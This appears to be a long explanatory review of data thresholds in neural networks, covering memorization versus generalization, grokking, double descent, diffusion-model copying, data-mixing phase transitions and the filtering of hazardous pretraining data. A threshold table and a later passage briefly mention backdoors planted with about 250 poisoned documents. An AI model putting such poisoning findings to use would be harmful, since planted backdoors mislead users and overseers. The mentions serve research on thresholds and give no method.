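Repeating examples might help because the network has fewer separate answers to memorize. To measure the effect of this memorization, So and colleagues added four random binary digits to the end of each alignment table and kept them the same throughout training. No rule predicts these digits, so the network could only memorize them. It has 20,000 random digits to memorize with 5,000 examples, and 400,000 with 100,000 examples.

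On small training sets, networks learned the tables and the random digits at about the same speed and did poorly on new tables. On larger sets, they learned the tables first, although the random endings were much shorter. Early in learning, the three scores roughly followed the relation

accuracy on training tables ≈ accuracy on new tables + accuracy on random digits

This suggests that networks were learning the rule and memorizing examples at the same time. It could also explain why adding data sometimes made networks fit their training set sooner, because a partly learned rule gives many of the answers at once.

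The random digits took longer to memorize as the training set grew, so the time needed for memorizing may contribute to the slowdown in the original task. The test can't determine how much, because the original tables follow a rule, and a network that has learned the rule doesn't need to memorize them.

The same researchers looked for another cause in cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. The network received a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 if its two neighbors differ, and Rule 150 does so if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Rule 110 follows a less regular pattern. The rules differ in how well one can predict a cell from part of this information:

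| Rule | No cells known | Best single cell | Best two cells | All three cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 62.5% correct | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 90 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With Rule 110, a network can start with a simple guess and improve it. Extra data sped up learning at first and then made little difference, as in multiplication. Networks rarely generalized with Rule 150. With Rule 90, they showed a slowdown like the one in the alignment task.

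A small random sample can make Rule 90 easier to start learning. Among 2,000 random rows, the share of ones at a given position typically differs from 50% by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 points among 100,000 rows. These chance imbalances give the network weak clues from single cells, and the clues weaken further as the dataset grows.

To test this, the researchers trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones. In a row with 14 ones, two cells differ only 44% of the time, so always predicting 0 is right 56% of the time. With larger training sets, networks trained on these rows learned Rule 90 in far fewer training updates, though the test rows were still uniformly random. In a second test, they removed the single-cell clues from the first update of the automaton, and networks took longer on average to fit 2,000 training examples. Both tests also changed other properties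 of the rows, and nobody has measured comparable clues in the alignment task.

### Parity with repeated examples

Parity tasks show a similar advantage for small training sets, but for a different reason. The network receives 20 binary digits and has to determine whether the sum of six of them is odd, without being told which six. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a four-layer transformer learned this perfectly from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. With the larger set, even the training loss stayed high, so the network had neither memorized the examples nor found the rule. Most of the networks they tested could learn the task from 10,000 examples over 1,000 epochs, or 10 million examples counting repeats.

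In these runs, a smaller set also meant more repetition. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, separated set size from repetition by using the entire training set at every step, so that each example was seen once per step whatever the size of the set. On the same parity task, a simple two-layer network learned from 16,384 examples in 1,500 steps but needed more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. The smaller set therefore required fewer exposures per example, and the network processed less than one-eightieth as many examples in total, counting repeats.

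They attribute this to random imbalances in a small sample, which make the weights in the output layer grow faster. Larger output weights then amplify the training signal for the input layer, which has to find the six relevant digits. In a simplified model, the output weight grows at a rate proportional to 1/√*N* for *N* examples. Training first on a small set with random labels sped up later learning about as much as training first on one with the real labels.

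The advantage of the small set nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues chose a suitable learning rate for each layer, and disappeared entirely with suitable starting weights. A comparison of dataset sizes under a single training setup may therefore partly measure how well the setup suits each size. Liu and colleagues don't expect this advantage in all tasks, and linear regression, for example, doesn't show it.

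This conflicts in part with the explanation based on clues from single inputs. In the parity experiments, small sets kept their advantage even after the researchers removed the imbalances in individual digits and the digits' correlations with the answer. But adding such clues did help with Rule 90, which is also a parity rule, on two cells. Both mechanisms may be real, and their importance may depend on the task and the network.

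### Designing a convincing experiment

A convincing experiment would test every combination of several item counts and several numbers of exposures per item. For task diversity, it could repeatedly double the number of tasks from 1,000 to 64,000 and train on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 sequences per task. Comparing runs with the same number of sequences per task would show the effect of adding tasks. Comparing runs with the same total number of sequences, such as 8,000 tasks with 1,000 sequences each and 2,000 tasks with 4,000 each, would show the effect of spreading the same training over more tasks.

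If every sequence is new, more exposures also provide more information about each task. Some runs should therefore repeat a fixed pool of sequences to separate the effect of more training from the effect of more data.

Each combination needs many seeds near the suspected threshold. If the true success rate is 28%, 20 runs will all fail only about one time in 700. The experimenter should also tune the learning rate separately for each dataset size and report unfinished runs as taking longer than the limit instead of dropping them. A continuous measure, such as the network's distance from the memorizing and generalizing predictors, can show whether the network is still changing when its accuracy looks constant.

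The main test is whether the threshold stays in place as training gets longer. Imagine that networks with up to 5,000 tasks memorize within a certain training budget, and those with more tasks don't. This table compares two possible reasons. In one, every task needs the same amount of practice, so memorization takes longer in proportion to the number of tasks. In the other, the waiting time follows the formula from the Markov chain experiments, with a true limit at 7,000:

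| Training budget | Threshold if each task needs equal practice | Threshold with a true limit at 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
| 4 times as long | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| 16 times as long | 80,000 | 6,500 |
| 64 times as long | 320,000 | 6,750 |

Runs at the original training budget can't separate the effect of data from that of training time, but a few longer runs can. Training until nothing changes would be better, but it often takes too much compute. The largest combination in the proposed grid already requires 4.1 billion sequences, 32 times as many as a run in the main regression experiment. Researchers can instead measure waiting times below the threshold and extrapolate, as long as they test the prediction with at least a few longer runs.

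By these standards, the main claims about data thresholds have different gaps:

| Claimed threshold | Strongest control so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks in regression | More data with the tasks held fixed | Much longer runs and many seeds near the threshold |
| First threshold in Markov chains | Many seeds and direct changes to learning speed | Runs that repeat a fixed pool of sequences |
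| Second threshold in Markov chains | Extrapolated waiting times | Long runs on both sides of the predicted limit |
| Critical size for modular addition | Fixed training sets and millions of epochs | A size that doesn't depend on the starting weights |
| Upper limit for multiplication modulo 67 | Longer training, which removed the limit at 100 million examples | Longer runs with unlimited fresh examples |
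| Number of levels in video games | Several seeds and closely spaced level counts | Runs with equal practice per level |
| Number of poisoned documents for a backdoor | Different amounts of clean text for the same model size | Counts between 100 and 250 |

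## How do data thresholds compare with jumps over training time and model size?

Some data thresholds are really thresholds in training time. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, training ten times as long raises the number of images needed to keep them from copying their training images about tenfold. Other data thresholds depend on how much a network can store, and a larger network may need either more or less data to generalize.

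### Training images and training time

A diffusion model would minimize its training loss by memorizing the training images and turning any noise into one of them. In practice, large diffusion models mostly produce new images.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) found that whether a diffusion model copies its training photos or generates new images depends on the size of the dataset. They trained networks on 1 to 100,000 photos of faces. Networks trained on up to 100 photos generated copies of them, and those trained on 1,000 generated distorted versions. With 100,000, two networks trained on separate sets of photos produced nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise, so each had learned what faces have in common rather than the details of its own training set.

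Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed the change over training time. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small photos of faces and checked regularly for copies. Good images appeared after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photos. The time at which copying began grew in proportion to the number of photos, *n*:

*t*<sub>copy</sub> ≈ 300*n*

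If all runs stop at the same step, the networks trained on the fewest photos will have started copying and the others won't:

| Training stops after | Networks copy if they have fewer than |
|---|---|
| 300,000 steps | 1,000 photos |
| 3 million steps | 10,000 photos |
| 30 million steps (extrapolated) | 100,000 photos |

An experimenter who tried only one training length would see a data threshold and could easily mistake it for a fixed property of the network. The share of copies also rises slowly once copying begins. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found the same proportionality on another set of images and describe the transition as gradual but with a clear starting point.

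Bonnaire and colleagues still found the delay with more photos when they used the whole training set at every step. Each photo was then used equally often whatever the size of the set, so the delay can't be due only to the fact that a network usually trains on each photo less often, over the same number of steps, when the set is larger.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, offer a different explanation. To copy one of *n* training photos, a network has to learn details specific to that photo, which supplies only 1/*n* of the training signal. Features that many photos share get a signal from all of them, so the time to learn these doesn't depend on *n*. The researchers derived this result for kernel machines, and also found that a diffusion model that generates text began copying later in proportion to dataset size.

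A shortage of data can also create a threshold that longer training doesn't remove. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. If the grammar has *v* symbols at each level, *m* ways to expand each symbol and *L* levels, the number of strings needed to learn all of it is roughly

*v* · *m*<sup>*L*+1</sup>

A grammar with 16 symbols, four expansions and three levels gives 4,096 strings. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only when it began copying its training data. When trained on 16,384 strings, the model learned the grammar first and began copying much later.

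Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that above some dataset size, a network never copies its training images, because the network is too small to represent them all. In their simplified model, this happens when there are more training examples than hidden units.

### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random sequences, which contain no general rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many of these bits a network had stored by measuring how much better than chance it predicted the tokens.

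As the training set grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One network with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25.1 million bits, or the content of some 35,700 sequences:

| Training sequences | Information in the training set | Largest share the network can store |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 million bits | 100% |
| 35,700 | 25.1 million bits | 100% |
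| 100,000 | 70.4 million bits | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 704 million bits | 3.6% |

When Morris and colleagues trained on web text instead, networks began to generalize once the information in the training set exceeded the networks' capacity. The researchers suggest that a network that can't store every example has to save space by storing what the examples have in common.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to one family of networks and one training procedure. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Training time also matters. One network stored about 3.6 million bits from moderately large training sets but only 2 million from a set of 8 million sequences, and the researchers expected the lower total to rise with more training.

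A network can also generalize when it has enough capacity to memorize its training data. The diffusion models that Favero and colleagues trained had ample capacity to do this, but they generalized before they memorized it.

### Double descent

Morris and colleagues also found that test loss rose as the information in the training set approached a network's capacity, then fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity. This is an example of double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

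Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the effect with a simple case. A linear model has *d* coefficients to learn from *n* noisy examples. Training starts with all coefficients at zero and continues until the training error stops falling. If the true coefficient vector has length 1 and the noise has variance σ², the expected test error, leaving out the unavoidable noise, is approximately

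(1 − *n*/*d*) + σ² · *n*/(*d* − *n*) if *n* < *d*

σ² · *d*/(*n* − *d*) if *n* > *d*

In the first formula, 1 − *n*/*d* is the error from directions that the examples don't cover, and the other term is the error from fitting noise. For 1,000 coefficients and a noise variance of 0.01, the formulas give:

| Examples | Test error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
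| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error five times as large. With far fewer examples than coefficients, many solutions fit the data exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest coefficients. With as many examples as coefficients, only one solution fits, and it generally needs huge coefficients to reproduce the noise. With more examples than coefficients, the model can't fit all the noise, and the effect of the noise averages out.

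The peak therefore appears where the model can only just fit its training set. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) describes the same peak when the number of parameters varies instead of the number of examples.

Researchers account for training time with effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) compares this quantity with the actual number of training examples. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes a hypothesis that it increases with training time. If so, longer training could move a network past the peak in test error, as adding parameters does.

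An experiment in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) varied training time and model size together, using images with 20% of the labels wrong. Networks above a certain width showed double descent over training time. Narrower ones did not reduce their test error within 4,000 epochs.

*What causes the test error?* (2020) notes that a well-chosen ridge penalty eliminates double descent in linear regression. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar measures may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

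Fitting noise may not explain every case either. Marion and Wu measured how closely generated images matched real ones and saw a double descent during training. The pattern was the same whether they compared the images with the training set or the test set, and they could not explain it.

### Larger networks can need less data or more

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. A network of width 64 got nearly all new sums right after training on 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000, so the larger network had a smaller critical dataset size.

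The same experiments showed double descent over model size. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on new sums rose with width, then fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, and rose again in wider networks. Huang and colleagues explain this as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The smallest networks can't memorize every example, so they have to lower their loss partly by generalizing. Medium-sized networks can memorize every example, and doing so takes smaller weights than generalizing. In larger networks, the generalizing circuit becomes more efficient. With 4,000 examples, the dip disappeared and accuracy rose steadily with width.

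Model size had the opposite effect in experiments on in-context regression. When Raventós and colleagues made their small transformer wider or deeper, the threshold number of distinct tasks rose. Widening their larger main transformer did not change the threshold, so model size may affect it only up to a certain size.

Both results can be true because extra size can help a network either memorize or learn a general rule. In the addition experiments, networks of width 32 or more could memorize their training sets, and they trained long enough for weight decay to favor the more efficient circuit. Extra width apparently helped the general circuit more than it helped memorization. In regression, memorizing the tasks gives a lower training loss than the general rule. A larger network can store more tasks and may memorize them faster, so more tasks are needed to keep it from memorizing. This explanation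 is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they also differed in their tasks and training procedures.

In diffusion models, model size may not affect the data threshold. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it began copying training images. The smallest dataset that let a network produce good images before it began copying therefore stayed at around 300 photos, at least for networks with 1 to 16 million parameters.

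In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), wider networks memorized training examples much sooner than narrower ones but didn't generalize any sooner. A network of width 4,096 memorized over 95% of its training examples within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had memorized barely 10% after 100,000 epochs.

Marion and Wu argue that the ratio of capacity to data can't explain such results by itself. In their experiments, larger networks began copying sooner and larger datasets delayed copying, but both improved the best images produced before copying began.

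### How large must a network be to grok?

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) looked for the model size at which a delay appears between memorizing and generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the table for division modulo a prime *p*. The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized without a delay, and still larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

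A capacity limit doesn't fully explain why smaller networks showed no delay, because networks with well over the capacity needed to memorize the training set also generalized without one. Song and Ye measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, using random labels. For *p* = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and memorizing each answer takes about 6.8 bits, or about 43,000 bits in total. A network would therefore need about 55,000 parameters to memorize them all.

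The better predictor was a race between memorizing and generalizing. The researchers measured how long each network took to learn the division rule, and how long it took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Memorization time, in epochs, depended mainly on the fraction *f* of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

*t*<sub>memorize</sub> ≈ 12.1 · e<sup>11.1*f*</sup>

Memorizing takes about 37 epochs when the answers fill 10% of the network's capacity and about 3,100 when they fill 50%. The same data fills a smaller fraction *f* of a larger network's capacity, so a larger network memorizes faster. It also learns the rule faster, but at first the time to memorize falls more steeply with size. The delay should appear at the size where memorizing becomes faster than learning the rule.

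Across ten primes, this crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the network size at which the delay appeared. However, the delay typically appeared in networks about 32% smaller than predicted, and the mismatch varied with the training settings.

In this race, a larger prime means more examples to memorize, so grokking could disappear for large enough tables. Song and Ye predicted that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorize first. They still found a few network sizes at which all ten runs had a delay for the primes 173, 181 and 191. They found none for 193, 197 or 199, although networks could still generalize for those primes.

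### What a jump means on each axis

A jump over training time happens within a single run, so researchers can save copies of the network before and after it, compare their circuits, and restart from a saved copy with different data. A jump over data or model size appears only when researchers compare separate runs, which may also differ in their seeds, how well the learning rate suits them, and how close they are to a final solution.

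A jump on one axis doesn't imply a jump on another. In the experiment on IMDB reviews, accuracy jumped during training but rose gradually with the size of the training set.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described jumps in performance as model size increases. Some of these jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but later work found others that remain when the scores are continuous.

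Huang and colleagues created a jump with model size by adding a second task. They mixed 3,000 sums with at least as many subtraction problems that had random answers, which a network could only memorize. Networks then failed on new sums until they were about 1,570 times as large as a network that learned addition alone. The researchers suggest that the random answers keep a network memorizing unless it has plenty of spare capacity. When they reserved separate parameters for each task, smaller networks could generalize.

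A shortage of storage alone doesn't explain this result, because doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the required model size. Huang and colleagues also reported only the best of three runs at each size. A score near zero means that all three failed, but a high score could come from one lucky run, so the average might rise more gradually.

| Axis | Signature | Usual cause | Best test |
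|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Separate runs reach different solutions as the number or variety of examples changes | More data makes memorizing slower or costlier, or provides enough information to determine the rule | Train for longer at several dataset sizes and check whether the threshold moves |
| Training time | One network changes its behavior during a run | The parts of a circuit start to work together, or a slower solution replaces a faster one | Compare saved copies of the network and repeat the run with other seeds |
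| Model size | Larger networks have an ability that smaller ones trained on the same data lack | Extra size changes how much a network can store and how fast it learns each solution | Use continuous scores and many seeds, and tune the training for each size |

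## Could a growing pretraining corpus cause sudden capability gains in frontier models?

A growing corpus could cause a model to learn individual facts and narrow skills suddenly, but a sudden gain in overall ability is much less likely. In controlled experiments, language models learned almost nothing from a specialized dataset until the dataset's share of the training text or the model's size passed a threshold. A large corpus contains material with many different thresholds, so the small jumps tend to average out into a smooth curve. A broader jump is most plausible when developers add a large amount of uniform new data at once.

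### How large-scale pretraining differs from small experiments

In the regression experiments, researchers could change the number of tasks and keep almost everything else fixed. Developers of large models usually change the corpus, the model and the amount of compute together. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a partial exception in which four of the models, with roughly 4 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Comparing these four could reveal thresholds in model size, but not in data.

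Large models are also trained on most documents only once or a few times, whereas the networks that learned modular addition were trained on each sum thousands of times.

Nobody can count the tasks in a web corpus. A single recipe page may give a model practice in grammar, unit conversion and putting steps in order. Developers count tokens instead and sort them into broad categories. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, lists 19 categories, including web text, code, math and law.

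The data mixture often changes during training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers favored diverse data for the first 15 trillion tokens, about 75% of pretraining, and high-quality data after that. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes four successive mixtures, of 6.4, 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion tokens. If a model's ability jumps partway through such a run, the cause could be the new mixture rather than the growing amount of data.

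### A dataset that has no effect until its share is large enough

The clearest evidence for jumps comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed biographies of invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, with ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture and checked how many of the facts each model could complete.

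Researchers trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including repeated passes through 320,000 biographies. Its accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the text rose from 10% to 25%, and improved steadily only above 30%. The accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and varied model size, accuracy rose from near zero to above 60% over a narrow range of sizes. The transitions also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

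Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. As the share fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy first grew in inverse proportion to the share, then exponentially or faster. Training for this long is a stronger control than most experiments on data thresholds have, although it can't prove that the model would never learn.

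Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how a model divides its limited capacity between the two kinds of text. Suppose biographies make up a share *r* of the data, and a particular fact comes up with probability *p* in the biographies. Spending one more bit of capacity on such facts lowers the average loss by

*r* · *p*

The benefit of spending that bit on web text shrinks as the model learns more of it. If the web loss falls as *A* · *M*<sup>−*α*</sup> with capacity *M*, the benefit is

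(1 − *r*) · *Aα* · *M*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>

While the benefit from web text is larger, the best use of capacity is to ignore the biographies completely. Setting the two benefits equal gives the threshold. When *r* is small, it is approximately

*r*<sub>threshold</sub> ∝ 1 / (*p* · *M*<sup>*α*+1</sup>)

Suppose the two benefits are equal at a capacity of 100 million bits, and storing all the biographies takes 20 million bits. A model with a capacity of 100 million bits stores none of them, one with 110 million stores half, and one with 120 million stores them all. Beyond that, extra capacity goes to web text again. The transition is narrow because the biographies are small compared with everything else the model stores.

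The theory also explains why discarding data can help. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies when it trained on all of them. When the researchers kept a random 56.25%, each remaining biography appeared more often, and accuracy on the full set rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

### What happens when the corpus and the model grow together

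The formula gives the minimum frequency at which a fact must appear in the training text for a model to learn it. This minimum falls as the model grows. Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies. The minimum frequency fell in proportion to *M*<sup>−1.152</sup>, where *M* is the model's size. The exponent was close to the predicted −1.283. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare.

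If the corpus also grows tenfold, a fact at the new minimum frequency appears 10/14 as many times as one at the old minimum did, or about 30% fewer. A fact that appears the same number of times in both corpora could then cross the threshold. If only the corpus grows, that fact makes up a smaller share of the text and could drop below the threshold. This calculation assumes that training is long enough for the model to make the best use of its capacity. A smaller share may also matter less for some behaviors, since a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference to the 250-document backdoor.

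To study released models, Gu and colleagues used visits to Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how often facts appear in training data. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models generally knew facts that were less popular, and the minimum popularity a fact needed for a model to know it fell roughly as a power law with model size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports that the smaller of its two models did much worse on knowledge tests and attributes this to its lower number of parameters, but a comparison of two sizes can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

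Thresholds may also affect reasoning. Gu and colleagues found similar transitions when they mixed in examples of calculating the slope between two points. But they expect transitions to be less visible in a varied dataset such as Wikipedia, because its contents have different thresholds.

### Rare examples that make later training possible

A small amount of pretraining data can have an effect that appears only after reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial math problems. Some of the problems came from a second setting, which had a different story but the same math. The researchers varied the share of these problems in the data and used only the simplest ones. All models then received the same reinforcement learning on problems of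 every difficulty in both settings. Models with 0% or 0.1% of their pretraining data from the second setting failed to transfer their skills to it, while models with 1% solved even its hardest problems far more often.

The threshold lies somewhere in a tenfold range, so the change may not be sharp. The number of examples and their share of the data also increased together, and the length of reinforcement learning stayed the same.

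That last limitation matters, according to an experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained small language models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed twice, it is better to try another tool, such as a hammer. They varied how often the pretraining games showed players switching tools after two failures, then trained the models by reinforcement learning.

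Models rarely learned the switch for only some obstacles. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of nine rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for only some. When the switch appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions in pretraining, most runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned it.

This apparent data threshold moved with the training budget. The models learned from groups of attempts at the same problem, and they could learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt used it and succeeded. The researchers used the pretrained model to calculate the expected number of such groups. An expected number of about 10 gave a 10% chance of learning the switch, 35 gave a 50% chance and 80 gave a 90% chance. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before, and a formula based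 on the expected number of groups had predicted 15.1. The models had at most 85 million parameters, so larger ones may not need the same 35 groups for a 50% chance.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that changing the composition of the pretraining data changed which of three phases appeared as models learned to compare entities, and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

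### How many jumps add up to a smooth curve

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. In the K2-Horizon family, the four models trained on the same corpus followed nearly identical loss curves after rescaling. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how smooth loss curves could arise even if a model learns every skill suddenly.

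They assume that each prediction depends on one skill and that a model learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples, *τ*. The frequency of the *k*th most common skill is proportional to *k*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>. With *D* training examples, the number of skills learned grows as (*D*/*τ*)<sup>1/(*α*+1)</sup>, and the avoidable loss shrinks as

*D*<sup>−*α*/(*α*+1)</sup>

For example, let *α* be 1 and *τ* be 100. The *k*th skill then appears in a fraction 0.608/*k*² of the examples:

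| Training examples | Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Skill number 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,450 | 10 | 5.8% | Not learned |
| 65,800 | 20 | 3.0% | Not learned |
| 263,200 | 40 | 1.5% | Learned |
| 1,052,800 | 80 | 0.8% | Learned |

Each time the data quadruples, the remaining loss roughly halves. The model learns skill 30 suddenly at about 148,000 examples, and results on a test of that skill alone would jump from failure to success. But learning it removes less than 0.07% of the original avoidable loss, because so few examples need it.

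Michaud and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained on 500 parity problems of different frequencies. The networks learned each problem suddenly, but the average loss followed a power law. The pattern was less clear in language models, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This could mean that predicting a token usually takes several skills, or that learning is gradual. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

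The biography results are consistent with the power law. All the invented people appeared about equally often, so the model crossed the threshold for all of them at nearly the same point. Natural facts and skills vary widely in frequency, so the model crosses their thresholds at different points. Scores on a benchmark could still jump if it tests one skill, or several with similar thresholds. Performance in a whole subject could also jump if developers add a large, uniform dataset about it, because this raises the frequency of many related skills at once.

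### Who expects jumps and who expects smooth progress?

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are looking at different levels of detail. Gu and colleagues expect a model to miss a particular fact or procedure entirely when it appears too rarely in the training data. Michaud and colleagues expect sudden gains on tasks that depend on one skill, but smooth progress on average.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also derives a power-law distribution of subtasks, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. If so, even individual skills would improve less abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect many apparent jumps to disappear when researchers use smoother metrics.

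Chance can also make capability gains surprising. In an experiment from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), training first on artificial data led a model with one random seed to learn to identify indirect objects within 5,000 steps of language training. Without that first stage, the ability had not appeared by then. A developer who trains one large model sees the result of only one seed, so the model's abilities may appear earlier or later than the average across seeds.

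The K2-Horizon developers relied on smooth scaling. They set learning rates with a rule fitted across model sizes and chose their data mixture by predicting its benchmark scores at full scale. Their matching loss curves are good evidence that average loss is predictable over roughly a tenfold range of model sizes. The curves are much weaker evidence about rare skills, because those skills barely affect average loss.

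### Is training data becoming more diverse?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are usable for training, after allowing for quality and repetition. Their institute, Epoch AI, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends at the time continued, models would use up this text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Some languages have much less text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content.

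Developers can repeat text, but with diminishing returns. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier findings that the first few passes through a corpus lower the loss nearly as much as the same amount of new text, but the benefit then falls sharply. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that some scaling laws model this by replacing the token count with an "effective" amount of data that has a ceiling. Developers can also filter text less strictly for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that when data is scarce and there is enough compute, filtering out nothing can be best, and that the amount of compute needed is predictable.

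Synthetic text has become a major source of pretraining data. K2-Horizon's developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of it, compared with the 22 trillion they trained most of their models on. Much synthetic text restates existing material. In one example from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rephrased articles totaling 1.3 million tokens into 840 million tokens of text and improved by 16.6% after training on it. Rephrasings by a weak model did not help.

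Rephrasing adds few new facts but makes existing ones more frequent, which could push them over a threshold. Gu and colleagues tested this on real Wikipedia biographies by adding compact summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the biographies' total share of the training data the same. A model learned about four times as many facts when the summaries amounted to 10% of the original tokens, and about 20 times as many when they amounted to 30%.

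Reinforcement learning adds training tasks, which developers can count. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 147 environments with 2,201,439 tasks, from finance to scientific research. Its model trained on 30,509 of those tasks (about 1.4%), so the supply of tasks was not the immediate limit. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks, environments and attempts per task-environment pair separately, because one can increase without the others.

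These reports do not show whether diversity is growing faster than size. The number of explicit tasks is growing, but for pretraining text, developers publish token counts and categories, not the number of distinct facts or skills. Rephrasing existing text can increase the token count much faster than the number of facts. Developers also draw on the same sources. For example, about 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) came from the public Nemotron datasets.

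### Removing a subject from the training data

Researchers can also test this in reverse, by filtering out data and checking which abilities disappear. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a final, shorter stage.

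The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject but showed no loss of general ability. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to reason about the subject.

The filter removed many harmless documents along with the relevant ones. To be more precise, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After whole-document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered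 model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

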